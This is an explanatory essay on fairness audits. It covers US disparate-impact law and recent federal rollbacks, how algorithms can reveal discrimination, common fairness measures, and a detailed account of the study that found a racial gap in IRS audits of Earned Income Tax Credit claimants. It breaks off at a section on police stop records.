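# Using AI to Find Discrimination in Institutions, and the Limits of Fairness Audits

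## What a fairness audit measures

A fairness audit is a systematic test of whether a decision process, or an algorithm used in one, treats groups of people differently. The groups are usually defined by a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex or age on which the law forbids discrimination. Tax agencies, police forces, hospitals, welfare offices and employers all make decisions that can be audited, such as whose tax return to examine, whom to search, whom to treat first or whom to hire, and most of them keep records of those decisions.

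Researchers use statistical models and AI to search an institution's records for unequal treatment, and sometimes find gaps that nobody had measured. Institutions also use these tools to make or guide decisions, and those systems then need fairness audits too. Both the searches and the audits take their vocabulary from US discrimination law and a handful of simple ratios.

### Disparity and discrimination

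A disparity is a measured difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. For example, *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) reports that Black Americans make up 15% of college-age people in the US but 6% of students at the top private universities. A gap that large points to serious barriers but doesn't show where they are. An admissions committee may have marked Black applicants down, or the applicants may have come from poorly funded schools and submitted weaker applications. The percentages also don't identify the particular decision and defendant that a court needs.

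US law recognizes two forms of discrimination. One is disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. An employer who prefers men for management jobs because women, on average, leave sooner is engaging in disparate treatment, even if the average is accurate and the employer has no hostility toward women.

A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. The founding case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the power company considered only employees with a high school diploma for promotion. The rule applied to everyone, but it drastically cut the number of Black employees who could qualify. The Court found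 that a diploma had little to do with job performance and held the rule unlawful, regardless of the company's motive.

The distinction matters for algorithms because most models in lending, medicine and criminal justice do not take race as an input. An auditor who asks only whether race was an input will usually find, correctly, that it was not. The model may still rely on a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for an unrecorded one. In a segregated city, a home address or the name of a high school gives a good deal of information about a person's race. Jung and colleagues conclude that the disparate-treatment test suits algorithms badly, and that it is more useful to test whether a model's effects on each group are justified.

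### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes how courts handle disparate-impact claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on discrimination at work. The person bringing the claim must first show, usually with statistics, that a specific practice produces a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity. For instance, a security firm that requires new guards to run a mile and a half in twelve minutes would have to show that the job requires this.

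If the employer succeeds, the claimant loses, however large the disparity, unless they can prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Such an alternative must serve the employer's purpose about as well, cause no undue hardship, and leave a smaller disparity. The security firm's claimant might show that a longer time limit would select equally good guards and admit more women.

### US law since April 2025

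The federal government has been cutting back disparate-impact enforcement for the past year and a half. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its disparate-impact regulation (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department did the same for schools in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August. According to the summary of Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency argued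 that such cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race.

That last point is the central objection to the doctrine. An employer who fears a lawsuit over statistics has a reason to hire by numbers, which is itself disparate treatment. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, built on it in June 2026. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that the office rejected the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. In the office's reading, the law reaches only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination." It would narrow the claim at every step:

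- The claimant would have to show that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity, with other practices and outside factors excluded.
- The employer would need only a rational or helpful connection to a valid business purpose, and the office presumes that aptitude tests and background checks have one.
- The alternative would have to serve the employer's purpose equally well.

An old disagreement about the purpose of disparate impact doctrine lies behind this. Kleinberg and colleagues describe two defenses of the doctrine. One treats it as a way of catching bad motives that nobody can prove directly. If an employer has no good reason for a rule that keeps women out, a court may suspect a bad one. The other ignores motive and objects to any poorly justified practice that holds down an already disadvantaged group. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts only the first defense, so anyone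 who holds the second will think the Office has removed the point of the law.

The EEOC has gone furthest in dismantling the rules and data collection used to detect discrimination. Its 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures tell employers how to test a hiring practice for adverse impact and how to justify one that has it. A proposal to withdraw the guidelines went to the White House for review in October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission's agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027, though the National Law Review notes that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. The agenda also includes a proposal to drop the accompanying recordkeeping requirements, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*. Separately, the commission voted 2-1 to stop collecting annual reports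 from employers on the race and sex of their workers. Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, dates the news to December 8, 2026 and notes that the agency had used such data for six decades to look for signs of discrimination.

Congress wrote the three-step test into Title VII in 1991, and neither an executive order nor an agency's opinion can remove it. Workers can still sue on their own, but a federal agency is now unlikely to bring the case for them. Some states also have their own disparate-impact laws.

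In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to admissions at four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) explains that a group of parents accuse the district of designing a race-neutral policy to disadvantage Asian American children. These students' share of places fell after the policy changed, but the lower courts dismissed the case because they were still not underrepresented compared with the pool of applicants. The justices will decide whether a group that alleges intentional discrimination through a neutral policy must show disproportionate harm at all. Because the claim is about intent, the ruling need not affect Title VII, although Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* says it could affect employment law. The case also shows that whether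 a policy appears to harm a group can depend on whether its results are compared with those of the old policy or with the pool of applicants.

### Why an algorithm may be easier to examine than a person

Kleinberg and colleagues, two economists, a computer scientist and a law professor, argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect, a claim they expect readers to find jarring. They start from the difficulty of examining human motives. People accused of discrimination may lie about their motives or may not know them. In a classic set of experiments, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help a stranger when others are standing around. However the researchers put the question, their subjects denied that the others had made any difference. A manager who hires people who "seemed like good workers" may likewise not know which features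 of an applicant influenced the decision, and nobody can rerun that decision in the manager's mind with the applicant's sex changed.

Statistics only partly fill the gap. Suppose a firm hired ten people for a job over five years and twenty qualifications might have mattered. No statistical analysis can show whether it passed over an equally qualified woman, because there are more possible explanations than hires. Even when there is enough data, a court may decline to apply a statistical pattern to one person. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia presented evidence that the state imposed the death penalty more often when the offender was Black and the victim white, but the Supreme Court required proof of discrimination in his own case.

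The next premise is that building a prediction model forces people to write down choices that a manager never has to write down. One program, the "trainer", searches past cases for patterns and produces a second program, the "screener", which scores each new applicant. Before the trainer can run, someone has to choose which past cases it learns from, which facts about people it uses, and the target, which is the quantity the model learns to predict, such as sales or length of service. Kleinberg and colleagues grant that nobody can tell what a complicated model will do by reading its code. But anyone with access can run it as often as they like and inspect the choices that produced it.

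From this they conclude that an investigator can trace a disparity to its source. It may come from the target, the inputs or the training procedure, or from real differences between groups that existed before the institution made any decision. Each has its own test:

- For the target, the investigator can compare the firm's choice with its other records. A firm that trained its model to predict punctuality will struggle to defend the choice if years of performance reviews and promotions rewarded something else.
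- For the inputs, the comparison is with what similar firms collect. A firm that gathered rankings of four-year colleges and nothing on two-year colleges, which Black students attend at higher rates, has left the model with less to go on for those applicants.
- For the training procedure, an outsider can repeat the training from the same data. If the outsider's version predicts the target much better, the firm may have built a poor model on purpose.

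An investigator can also use the screener to test whether a particular applicant would have passed with a different degree, or with the same record and a different sex. The investigator can also produce a series of rankings with smaller and smaller disparities and measure how much each one lowers predicted performance. This is nearly the evidence needed for the second and third steps of a disparate-impact claim.

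The firm in the earlier example prefers men as managers because women leave sooner. The same law applies whether a person or a model makes the decisions, but discrimination is much easier to prove when a model does. If a person decided, the claimant has to prove what that person was thinking, whereas a model's training data will show whether sex was an input, and experiments on the model will show whether it favors men even if it wasn't.

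Access to applicants' race or sex can make a model fairer, contrary to the common view that a fair model should be blind to both. Suppose managers rate men honestly but give every woman the lowest score. A model without access to sex has to interpret the ratings the same way for everyone, so it will underestimate the women. Given the applicants' sex and enough data, it can learn that the ratings predict sales only for men and disregard them for women. It is uncertain whether the law permits this use of sex. At the least, an auditor needs to know who belongs to which group, even if the model doesn't use that information.

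Kleinberg and colleagues say that detecting discrimination this way depends on institutions storing the training data, the target, the inputs and the procedure, and handing them over when someone challenges a decision. They warn that without rules requiring this, detection could become harder than it is now. Some systems, such as web search and online advertising, retrain so often that no earlier version remains to examine. Kleinberg and colleagues think a storage rule could be affordable even there, and point out that after the 2008 financial crisis Congress made firms record every transaction in a $400 trillion swaps market. Public agencies face another obstacle because they often buy their models from companies that treat the workings as proprietary.

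Refusal of access is the main objection to the argument, and Cen and colleagues show how it hinders claimants, who bear the burden of proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The obvious way to prove this is to build one, but a rejected applicant rarely has the computing power or the data to build a rival to a large commercial system. If the applicant asks for the training data or the model itself, the company replies that both are trade secrets, and a judge may agree.

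Cen and colleagues propose a way around this. Every possible model can be plotted by its error and its gap in selection rates between groups. The best achievable models form a curve, on which nobody can shrink the gap without adding error. If the employer's model sits well away from the curve, a less discriminatory alternative exists, and the claimant can show this without building it. Cen and colleagues derive a formula for the curve that a claimant can fit by training as few as seven small models and then extend to the size of the disputed one. So far they have tested it only on synthetic data. The method reduces the access a claimant needs, but the developer must still hand over a sample of the training data and estimates of the sizes of the model and its training set.

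A second difficulty is that Kleinberg and colleagues wrote in 2019 about models with a declared target, but many employers now screen applicants with large language models. These learn from huge amounts of text, and their developers never trained them to predict how well anyone would do a particular job. An investigator can still rerun such a system with a detail changed, but it makes much less sense to ask whether its target was a reasonable choice. Kleinberg and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds best for conventional scoring models in places where the law compels disclosure, and US federal policy on records is currently moving away from such requirements.

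### Where the evidence comes from

The oldest kind of fairness audit examines an institution's past decisions. An analyst compares how often the institution selected people from each group, using regression to hold other factors constant. Leaving out a relevant factor makes a justified difference look like bias, but including too many factors can hide bias. In *Griggs*, an analyst who held education constant would have compared Black employees who had diplomas with white employees who had diplomas and found a smaller gap, even though the dispute was about the diploma rule itself.

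Jung and colleagues show how large this effect can be, using 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York City police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, a gap of 13 to 14 percentage points. Controlling for every recorded circumstance reduced the gap to 3 or 4 points. But some of those circumstances, such as "furtive movements," are correlated with race and do little to predict whether someone has a weapon. So the researchers used the first two years of stops to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon, then compared people in the later stops who had the same estimated chance. The gap was about 15 points, larger than the raw one. These risk estimates are imperfect because officers see things they don't record. Even allowing for errors as large as those caused by deleting a key part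 of the police form, the researchers estimate a gap of at least 7.5 points.

When an algorithm makes or guides the decision, an auditor can run it on real or invented cases and compare the results by group. Because the auditor supplies all the inputs, there is no need to guess what information the decision-maker had. However, this test doesn't show what people do with the algorithm's output afterwards.

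The remaining method is to send matched fictitious applicants. In the best-known study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan mailed invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, identical except that half carried typically white names and half typically Black ones. The résumés with white names drew 50% more calls for interviews. Since nothing else differed, the names must have caused the gap, which makes this the clearest evidence of disparate treatment that researchers can get. However, it is evidence about employers in general and seldom proves that a particular employer discriminated. The method also cannot detect the kind of disparate impact found in *Griggs*, because a diploma rule excludes none of the invented applicants if they all have diplomas.

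### The measures, from one table

Suppose an agency scores 200 people, 100 from each of two groups, and flags everyone with a high score for investigation because they may owe it money. Suppose also that someone later learns which of the 200 did owe money.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, owes money | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, owes nothing | 20 | 8 |
| Not flagged, owes money | 10 | 16 |
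| Not flagged, owes nothing | 40 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome the model predicts. Here it is 40% in group A (30 plus 10) and 28% in group B. The selection rate is the share the agency flags, which is 50% in A and 20% in B.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the agency flagged anyway. In group A, 60 people owe nothing and the agency flagged 20 of them, a rate of 33%. In group B, it flagged 8 out of 72, or 11%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who owe nothing. That is 20 out of 50 in group A and 8 out of 20 in group B, or 40% in both.

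A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same probability of the outcome, whichever group they are in. This score has two levels, high and low. In each group, 60% of people with a high score owe money and 20% of people with a low score do, so the score is calibrated.

The same 200 decisions therefore look fair or unfair depending on the measure. An honest person in group A is three times as likely to face an investigation as an honest person in group B. The agency can correctly reply that a high score means the same thing in both groups and that its investigators waste the same share of their visits in each. When base rates differ, measures like these generally cannot all be equal across groups. This conflict became famous through COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending.

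Hiring audits mostly rely on a simpler figure, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the EEOC's 1978 guidelines, treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This employer just passes, but would fail with a ratio of 0.78 if it had selected one fewer woman. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to publish their impact ratios.

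A fixed threshold does not account for the number of people being compared. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) makes this weakness central to the case for proper statistical tests. If men and women had equal chances, a gap at least as wide as 50 against 40 out of 100 would still occur by luck about one time in six. With ten applicants of each sex, a single decision can move the ratio from 0.8 to 0.6. With 100,000 of each, a ratio of 0.82 would pass the rule even though luck could not plausibly explain the gap. Luck has a larger effect when auditors look at combinations such as older Black women, because each group is smaller.

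The rule also assumes that people want to be selected, so it can mislead when selection means being flagged for something unwanted. If an agency investigates 3% of one group and 1% of another, the first group is investigated at three times the rate of the second. But if the rule is applied to the people who are not investigated, the ratio is 97 to 99, or 0.98, which passes easily.

In practice, the agency could not fill in the table. It investigates only the people it flags, so it knows the top two rows but never learns which of the others owed money. This is the problem of selective labels, in which true outcomes are known only for the people the institution chose to examine. From its own files the agency can calculate its selection rates and false discovery rates, but not its base rates or false positive rates. The missing outcomes also distort any model trained on the files. Kleinberg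 and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by very able women and hires only women who interview badly. A model trained on the firm's records would predict that women perform worse than men with similar résumés. The most direct remedy is to examine some people at random, whatever their score, and record the results.

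## How a racial gap was found in US tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't ask taxpayers their race, so for a long time nobody could say whether it audited Black taxpayers more often than others. Kim Bloomquist noted in 2019 that the ten most heavily audited counties in the country were mostly Black, which hinted at a gap, but county figures don't show which residents the IRS audited.

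In January 2021 President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programs affected racial equity. According to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2023), Treasury economists responded by working with a Stanford team and letting it analyze anonymized tax records. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2024) covers about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for tax year 2014. It estimates that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

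### How the IRS audits low-income workers

Most of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which the government pays to low- and middle-income workers through the tax system. The credit is refundable, so a worker whose credit exceeds the tax due receives the difference in cash. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 to a family with three or more children. To count a child, the claimant must be a parent or another listed relative and must have lived with the child for more than half the year. People often get these rules wrong, and the government pays out about a quarter of the money improperly.

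The IRS conducts 94% of its audits of EITC claimants by mail. In about two-thirds of all its audits of claimants, it withholds the refund until the audit ends. If the claimant doesn't reply, the IRS generally disallows the credit.

A program called the Dependent Database selects about three-quarters of the claimants whom the IRS audits, and no examiner reviews its choices. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes how the program works. The program checks returns against child custody and support orders and against a Social Security file that links children to their parents. A scoring model then ranks the flagged returns.

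### Estimating race from a name and an address

To compare audit rates by race without data on taxpayers' race, Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer is Black from their first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically holds 600 to 3,000 people. They took the racial makeup of people with each first name from mortgage applications, and used census data for surnames and block groups.

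The method, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, starts from the Black share of the population and adjusts it for each proxy in turn. If 12% of taxpayers are Black, the odds that a given taxpayer is Black start at 12 to 88. If the taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the odds triple. If the surname is twice as common, they double. If Black people are four times as likely as others to live in the taxpayer's block group, they quadruple. The odds are now 288 to 88, a probability of 77%.

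Multiplying the ratios this way assumes that names and neighborhoods are unrelated within each racial group. That is probably false, since relatives share surnames and often live near one another. Even so, the average estimate was 12.2%, the same as the census figure for the Black share of the population. The estimates were roughly calibrated when the researchers checked them against taxpayers whose race they knew, although they were somewhat too low for EITC claimants. All three proxies were available for 73% of returns, and the researchers used whichever they had for the rest.

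### Why the estimates can't simply stand in for race

Labeling taxpayers as Black whenever their estimated probability of being Black was above 50% would put many people in the wrong group for a comparison. Where the researchers could check, that rule missed 32% of Black taxpayers and labeled 9% of the others as Black.

Elzayn and colleagues make two estimates directly from the probabilities. For the probabilistic estimate, they divide each taxpayer between the groups, so someone with an 80% probability of being Black counts as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. For the linear estimate, they fit a straight line to audit rates against this probability and read off the rates at 0% and 100%.

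Both estimates are biased, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, judging by their names and addresses, 1,000 taxpayers each have an 80% chance of being Black and another 1,000 each have a 20% chance. The table shows how many of them the tax agency audits.

| | 80% chance of being Black | 20% chance of being Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black taxpayers | 40 of 800 | 8 of 200 | 48 of 1,000 |
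| Other taxpayers | 6 of 200 | 16 of 800 | 22 of 1,000 |
| Everyone | 46 of 1,000 | 24 of 1,000 | 70 of 2,000 |

The true audit rates are 4.8% for Black taxpayers and 2.2% for others, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. A researcher without data on race sees only the bottom row.

The probabilistic estimate assigns Black taxpayers 80% of the 46 audits in the first column and 20% of the 24 in the second, or 41.6 in all, and assigns the other 28.4 to everyone else. The estimated gap is 4.16% minus 2.84%, or about 1.3 percentage points, which is half the true gap. The estimate is too low because the agency doesn't spread its audits evenly within each column. Black taxpayers make up 80% of the first column but receive 87% of its audits.

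The linear estimate uses the same bottom row, where audit rates rise from 2.4% to 4.6% as the probability rises from 20% to 80%. Extending the line to 0% and 100% gives rates of 1.7% and 5.3%, a gap of about 3.7 points. This gap is too large because extending the line this way attributes the whole difference between the columns to race. The agency also audits people in the first column more than people of the same race in the second, perhaps because they are poorer. The rates are 5% and 4% for Black taxpayers, and 3% and 2% for others.

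The true gap lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues prove that this always happens, in a large enough sample with calibrated probabilities, if two conditions hold:

- Among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, the agency on average audits Black taxpayers more than others.
- Among people of the same race, it on average audits those with a higher estimated probability more.

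In symbols, let *D* be the true gap and *b* the estimated probability. *Y* is 1 if the agency audits the taxpayer and 0 if not, and *B* is 1 if the taxpayer is Black and 0 if not. Then:

probabilistic estimate = *D* − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)] / Var(*B*)

linear estimate = *D* + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)] / Var(*b*)

The two covariances (Cov) measure the relationships in the two conditions. In the example, the corrections come to 1.28 and 1.07 points. If both covariances are negative, the true value still lies between the estimates, but the low estimate becomes the high one and vice versa. If one covariance is positive and the other negative, both estimates are too high or both are too low.

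The better names and addresses predict race, the closer together the bounds are. The probabilistic estimate is 36% of the linear one in the example and 60% in the tax data. If names and addresses identified everyone's race with certainty, the two estimates would be equal.

### Checking the conditions against self-reported race

There were reasons to expect both conditions to hold for US taxpayers. Black Americans marry at lower rates, and unmarried people are more likely to have problems with the credit's rules on children. Names and addresses therefore probably don't capture the whole relationship between race and audits. Some research also finds that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes, which would raise their audit rates compared with other Black taxpayers.

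Elzayn and colleagues tested the conditions using North Carolina's public voter files, in which most voters state their race. Treasury economists matched voters to taxpayers by name and address in a secure environment, and the test used about 1.6 million matched taxpayers. Both covariances were clearly positive for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants. Among people who didn't claim the credit, the second covariance was indistinguishable from zero, so the linear estimate can't serve as an upper bound for them.

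The matched records also allowed a direct check of the bounds. After the researchers weighted the North Carolina taxpayers to resemble the country, the gap by self-reported race was 1.28 points, inside the national bounds of 0.81 and 1.34. Among EITC claimants it was 2.39 points, inside the bounds of 1.95 and 2.89. The matched voters aren't a random sample of taxpayers, and weighting only partly corrects for that, but voter files from six other states gave similar results on the two conditions. Estimating race from addresses alone, which avoids the doubtful assumption about names, widened the national bounds to 0.70 and 1.74 points but didn't change the conclusion.

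### The size of the gap and where it arises

The IRS audited between 1.24% and 1.71% of Black taxpayers for tax year 2014, and between 0.36% and 0.43% of other taxpayers. Elzayn and colleagues found similar gaps for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018. Nearly all of the gap came from audits by mail. The rates were almost equal for audits in which an examiner meets the taxpayer.

Most of the racial gap in audit rates, 70% to 73%, arose among EITC claimants, because the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. Other ways of dividing up the gap put this share anywhere from 32% to 83%, so its exact size is uncertain. Only about a fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other people. Earlier writers had suggested this explanation. Stanford HAI reports that Black taxpayers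 made 21% of EITC claims but received 43% of EITC audits. Audit rates were highest for single men who claimed dependents, at 7.73% for Black men and 3.46% for others.

### Random audits as a way around selective labels

The gap might be justified if Black claimants underreported much more tax than others. The IRS's ordinary audit files can't show whether they do, because they cover only the people the agency chose to audit, a problem known as selective labels. If the agency rarely audits a certain kind of taxpayer, its files will contain few of their errors, however many they make.

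The audit results the IRS does have are also unreliable. GAO found that between 25% and 36% of the Dependent Database's audits in fiscal years 2017 to 2022 closed because the taxpayer never responded. When that happens before a refund goes out, the IRS withholds the money and records an error, even though some of these people were probably entitled to the credit. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond than others. Because the agency uses past results to plan future audits, it may audit more people who are unlikely to respond. IRS officials told GAO that recording nonresponse as an error overstates errors to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others.

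The IRS also audits a random sample of taxpayers each year to learn how accurate returns are. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, and between 2010 and 2014 they examined nearly 72,000. Because the sample was random, the results include people whom the ordinary process would not have selected. Elzayn and colleagues used the results to estimate how much tax Black claimants and other claimants underreport. They then combined these estimates with the ordinary audit files to calculate both groups' audit rates at each level of underreporting.

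Black claimants tended to underreport larger amounts. But when the researchers compared people who underreported similar amounts, they found that the IRS still audited Black claimants more at every level. Differences in how much people underreport therefore can't account for the whole gap.

### What happens when the target changes

Elzayn and colleagues also used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. They treated the EITC claimants in the random sample as if they were all the claimants in the country, ranked them by one of two targets, and "audited" the top 1.45%, the share the IRS actually audits. One target was the amount of refundable credits a person had overclaimed. The other was underreported tax from all sources, including hidden income.

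They ran the selection twice for each target, once using the true amounts, which no real agency could know in advance, and once using predictions from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The model was trained on much the same information as the IRS has. The figures below use the probabilistic estimate.

| How claimants are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
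|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Total underreported tax, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |

A model that selects tax returns for audit based on overclaimed credits nearly reproduces the actual racial gap in audits. If it selects them based on total underreported tax instead, the gap reverses, and other claimants face more audits than Black claimants.

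The reversal happens because the two targets pick out different mistakes. A person can't overclaim a credit by more than its maximum value, and the largest overclaims usually involve a child who doesn't qualify. Between 27% and 31% of Black claimants made an error about a dependent, compared with 15% or 16% of others. The law may be part of the reason, since it generally doesn't let an unmarried person claim a partner's child, even when that person helps support the child.

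Hidden income has no such ceiling. Some business owners earn too much to qualify for the EITC but report so little of their income that they appear to qualify. These claimants underreport the most tax, and they are disproportionately not Black. When the simulation picked the returns with the most underreported tax, 86% contained hidden business income, and the average underreported tax was $22,578. When it picked the returns with the largest credit overclaims, 80% had an error about a dependent, and the average was $9,595.

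A model can predict its target well and still produce a disparity because of what the target leaves out, as happened with a health-care score that predicted cost instead of illness. In an earlier version of the study, the way the target was defined also mattered. Stanford HAI reports that a model trained to predict whether someone had underreported at least $100 selected more Black taxpayers, while a model trained to predict the amount underreported selected fewer.

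The target explains only part of the gap. A perfect search for overclaimed credits would produce a gap of 1.08 points, but the actual gap is 1.96. Prediction errors probably account for some of the difference, since the simulated prediction model produced a gap of 1.75 points with the same target. Elzayn and colleagues also found uneven errors in the IRS's measure of whether someone has wrongly claimed a child. One possible cause is that birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers are more likely to lack the father's identity, which makes a legitimate claim harder to confirm.

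### The cost of a different target

Checking a business's income takes much more work than checking where a child lives. The average audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS $369.70, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. If the agency selected returns by predicted total underreporting instead of predicted credit overclaims and kept the same number of audits, the share of audits involving substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%.

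The annual cost would rise from about $13 million to $134 million, and the underreported tax found would rise from $2.3 billion to $4.1 billion. These figures don't account for appeals or for taxpayers who never pay. A more cautious estimate, based on the hours examiners spend on random audits, has the cost rising from $113 million to $408 million, which is still far less than the tax found.

However, the average return per dollar spent would fall from about $177 to about $31. The switch is attractive to an agency that can hire more examiners, but one with a fixed staff would have to audit far fewer claimants. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the IRS might eventually check more business deductions by mail. They also simulated a smaller change that kept the share of audits going to businesses the same. Selecting by total underreporting still produced a smaller racial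 gap than the IRS's actual selection.

The best argument for keeping the existing target is cost. IRS officials also told GAO that claims for the credit need more audits because they have high rates of improper payments. Federal law requires agencies to measure and report such payments, but according to Elzayn and colleagues, Congress doesn't require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax.

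### What the study can't show

The IRS keeps its selection methods secret so that taxpayers can't learn how to avoid an audit. It showed them to members of the research team but limited what the team could publish. The published simulations therefore use substitute models, and outsiders can't rerun the real model with a different target.

Three pieces of evidence make a convincing case that the target contributes to the real gap. Public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who don't qualify for refundable credits. The substitute model with that target produces a gap close to the real one. The IRS's actual audits of claimants follow predicted credit overclaims much more closely than predicted total underreporting. This evidence doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the target rather than from other parts of the system.

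Elzayn and colleagues consider disparate treatment unlikely among EITC claimants, because audit selection is largely automated and race isn't an input. They can't rule it out for people with higher incomes, since IRS staff choose some of those returns by hand. Their main comparison is between Black taxpayers and everyone else, so it could hide gaps affecting other groups. They also study only who gets audited, not how examiners conduct the audits or handle appeals.

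### What the IRS did next

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face higher audit rates. He said that the IRS did not and would not consider race when choosing whom to audit. In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) said that internal work had validated the study's general findings. It said it would substantially cut mail audits focused on refundable credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it was piloting two new ways of selecting claimants for audit. In *Prepared Remarks* to a Treasury advisory committee, Werfel (2023) promised to publish the pilots' results.

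The IRS blamed part of the gap on dishonest tax preparers who mislead their customers. According to IRS figures in the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), Black taxpayers made up 26% of the claimants who used high-risk preparers and 20% of claimants overall. The subcommittee was not persuaded at first and said it couldn't verify from these figures that preparers had contributed to the gap. The difference between 26% and 20% could explain only a little of a threefold gap in audit rates. The subcommittee also lacked the data to judge whether the new risk scores would work.

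The IRS did cut EITC audits. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reports that the number begun by the responsible IRS division fell by 53% in a year, from 183,607 to 86,521, while the division's other audits more than doubled. Fewer audits of EITC claimants should shrink the overall racial gap. But if the IRS selects the remaining cases as before, Black claimants are still about three to four times as likely as other claimants to be audited.

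The two pilots were meant to address how the IRS selects returns for audit. One tests a machine-learning replacement for the Dependent Database's rules. The other, which began in August 2024, looks for overstated business expenses and tests the study's finding that auditing more complex returns would raise more revenue with less disparity. Neither had produced results when TIGTA reported in May 2025. The IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the gap, although it agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

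GAO made six recommendations in April 2024, and the IRS accepted all of them. They included calculating error rates without the people who never responded, and checking the selection program for bias. Some of the program's risk scores dated from 2001 and differed by the taxpayer's sex. GAO lists all six recommendations as open, and its latest notes on the IRS's progress date from January 2025.

Since then the agency has had far fewer people to carry out such changes. *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (Williamson and Chen, 2026) reports that it lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025. Its audits brought in $3.5 billion less that fiscal year, according to *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (CBS News). A smaller staff makes cheap audits by mail more attractive, and so does the rise in improper payments of refundable credits. *IRS improper payments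 on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the improper share rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, September 2026) reports that middle-income earners remained the least likely to face an audit.

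## What police stop records show and what they leave out

US police stop more than 20 million drivers a year. Many agencies record each driver's race, so researchers don't have to estimate it from names and addresses, as they did with tax returns. But the IRS audits some returns at random, and police have no equivalent. Officers choose whom to stop and search, and nobody learns what the other drivers were carrying, which is the problem of selective labels again. Researchers have developed a series of tests to get around this problem, mostly by fixing flaws in earlier tests.

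### The Stanford Open Policing Project

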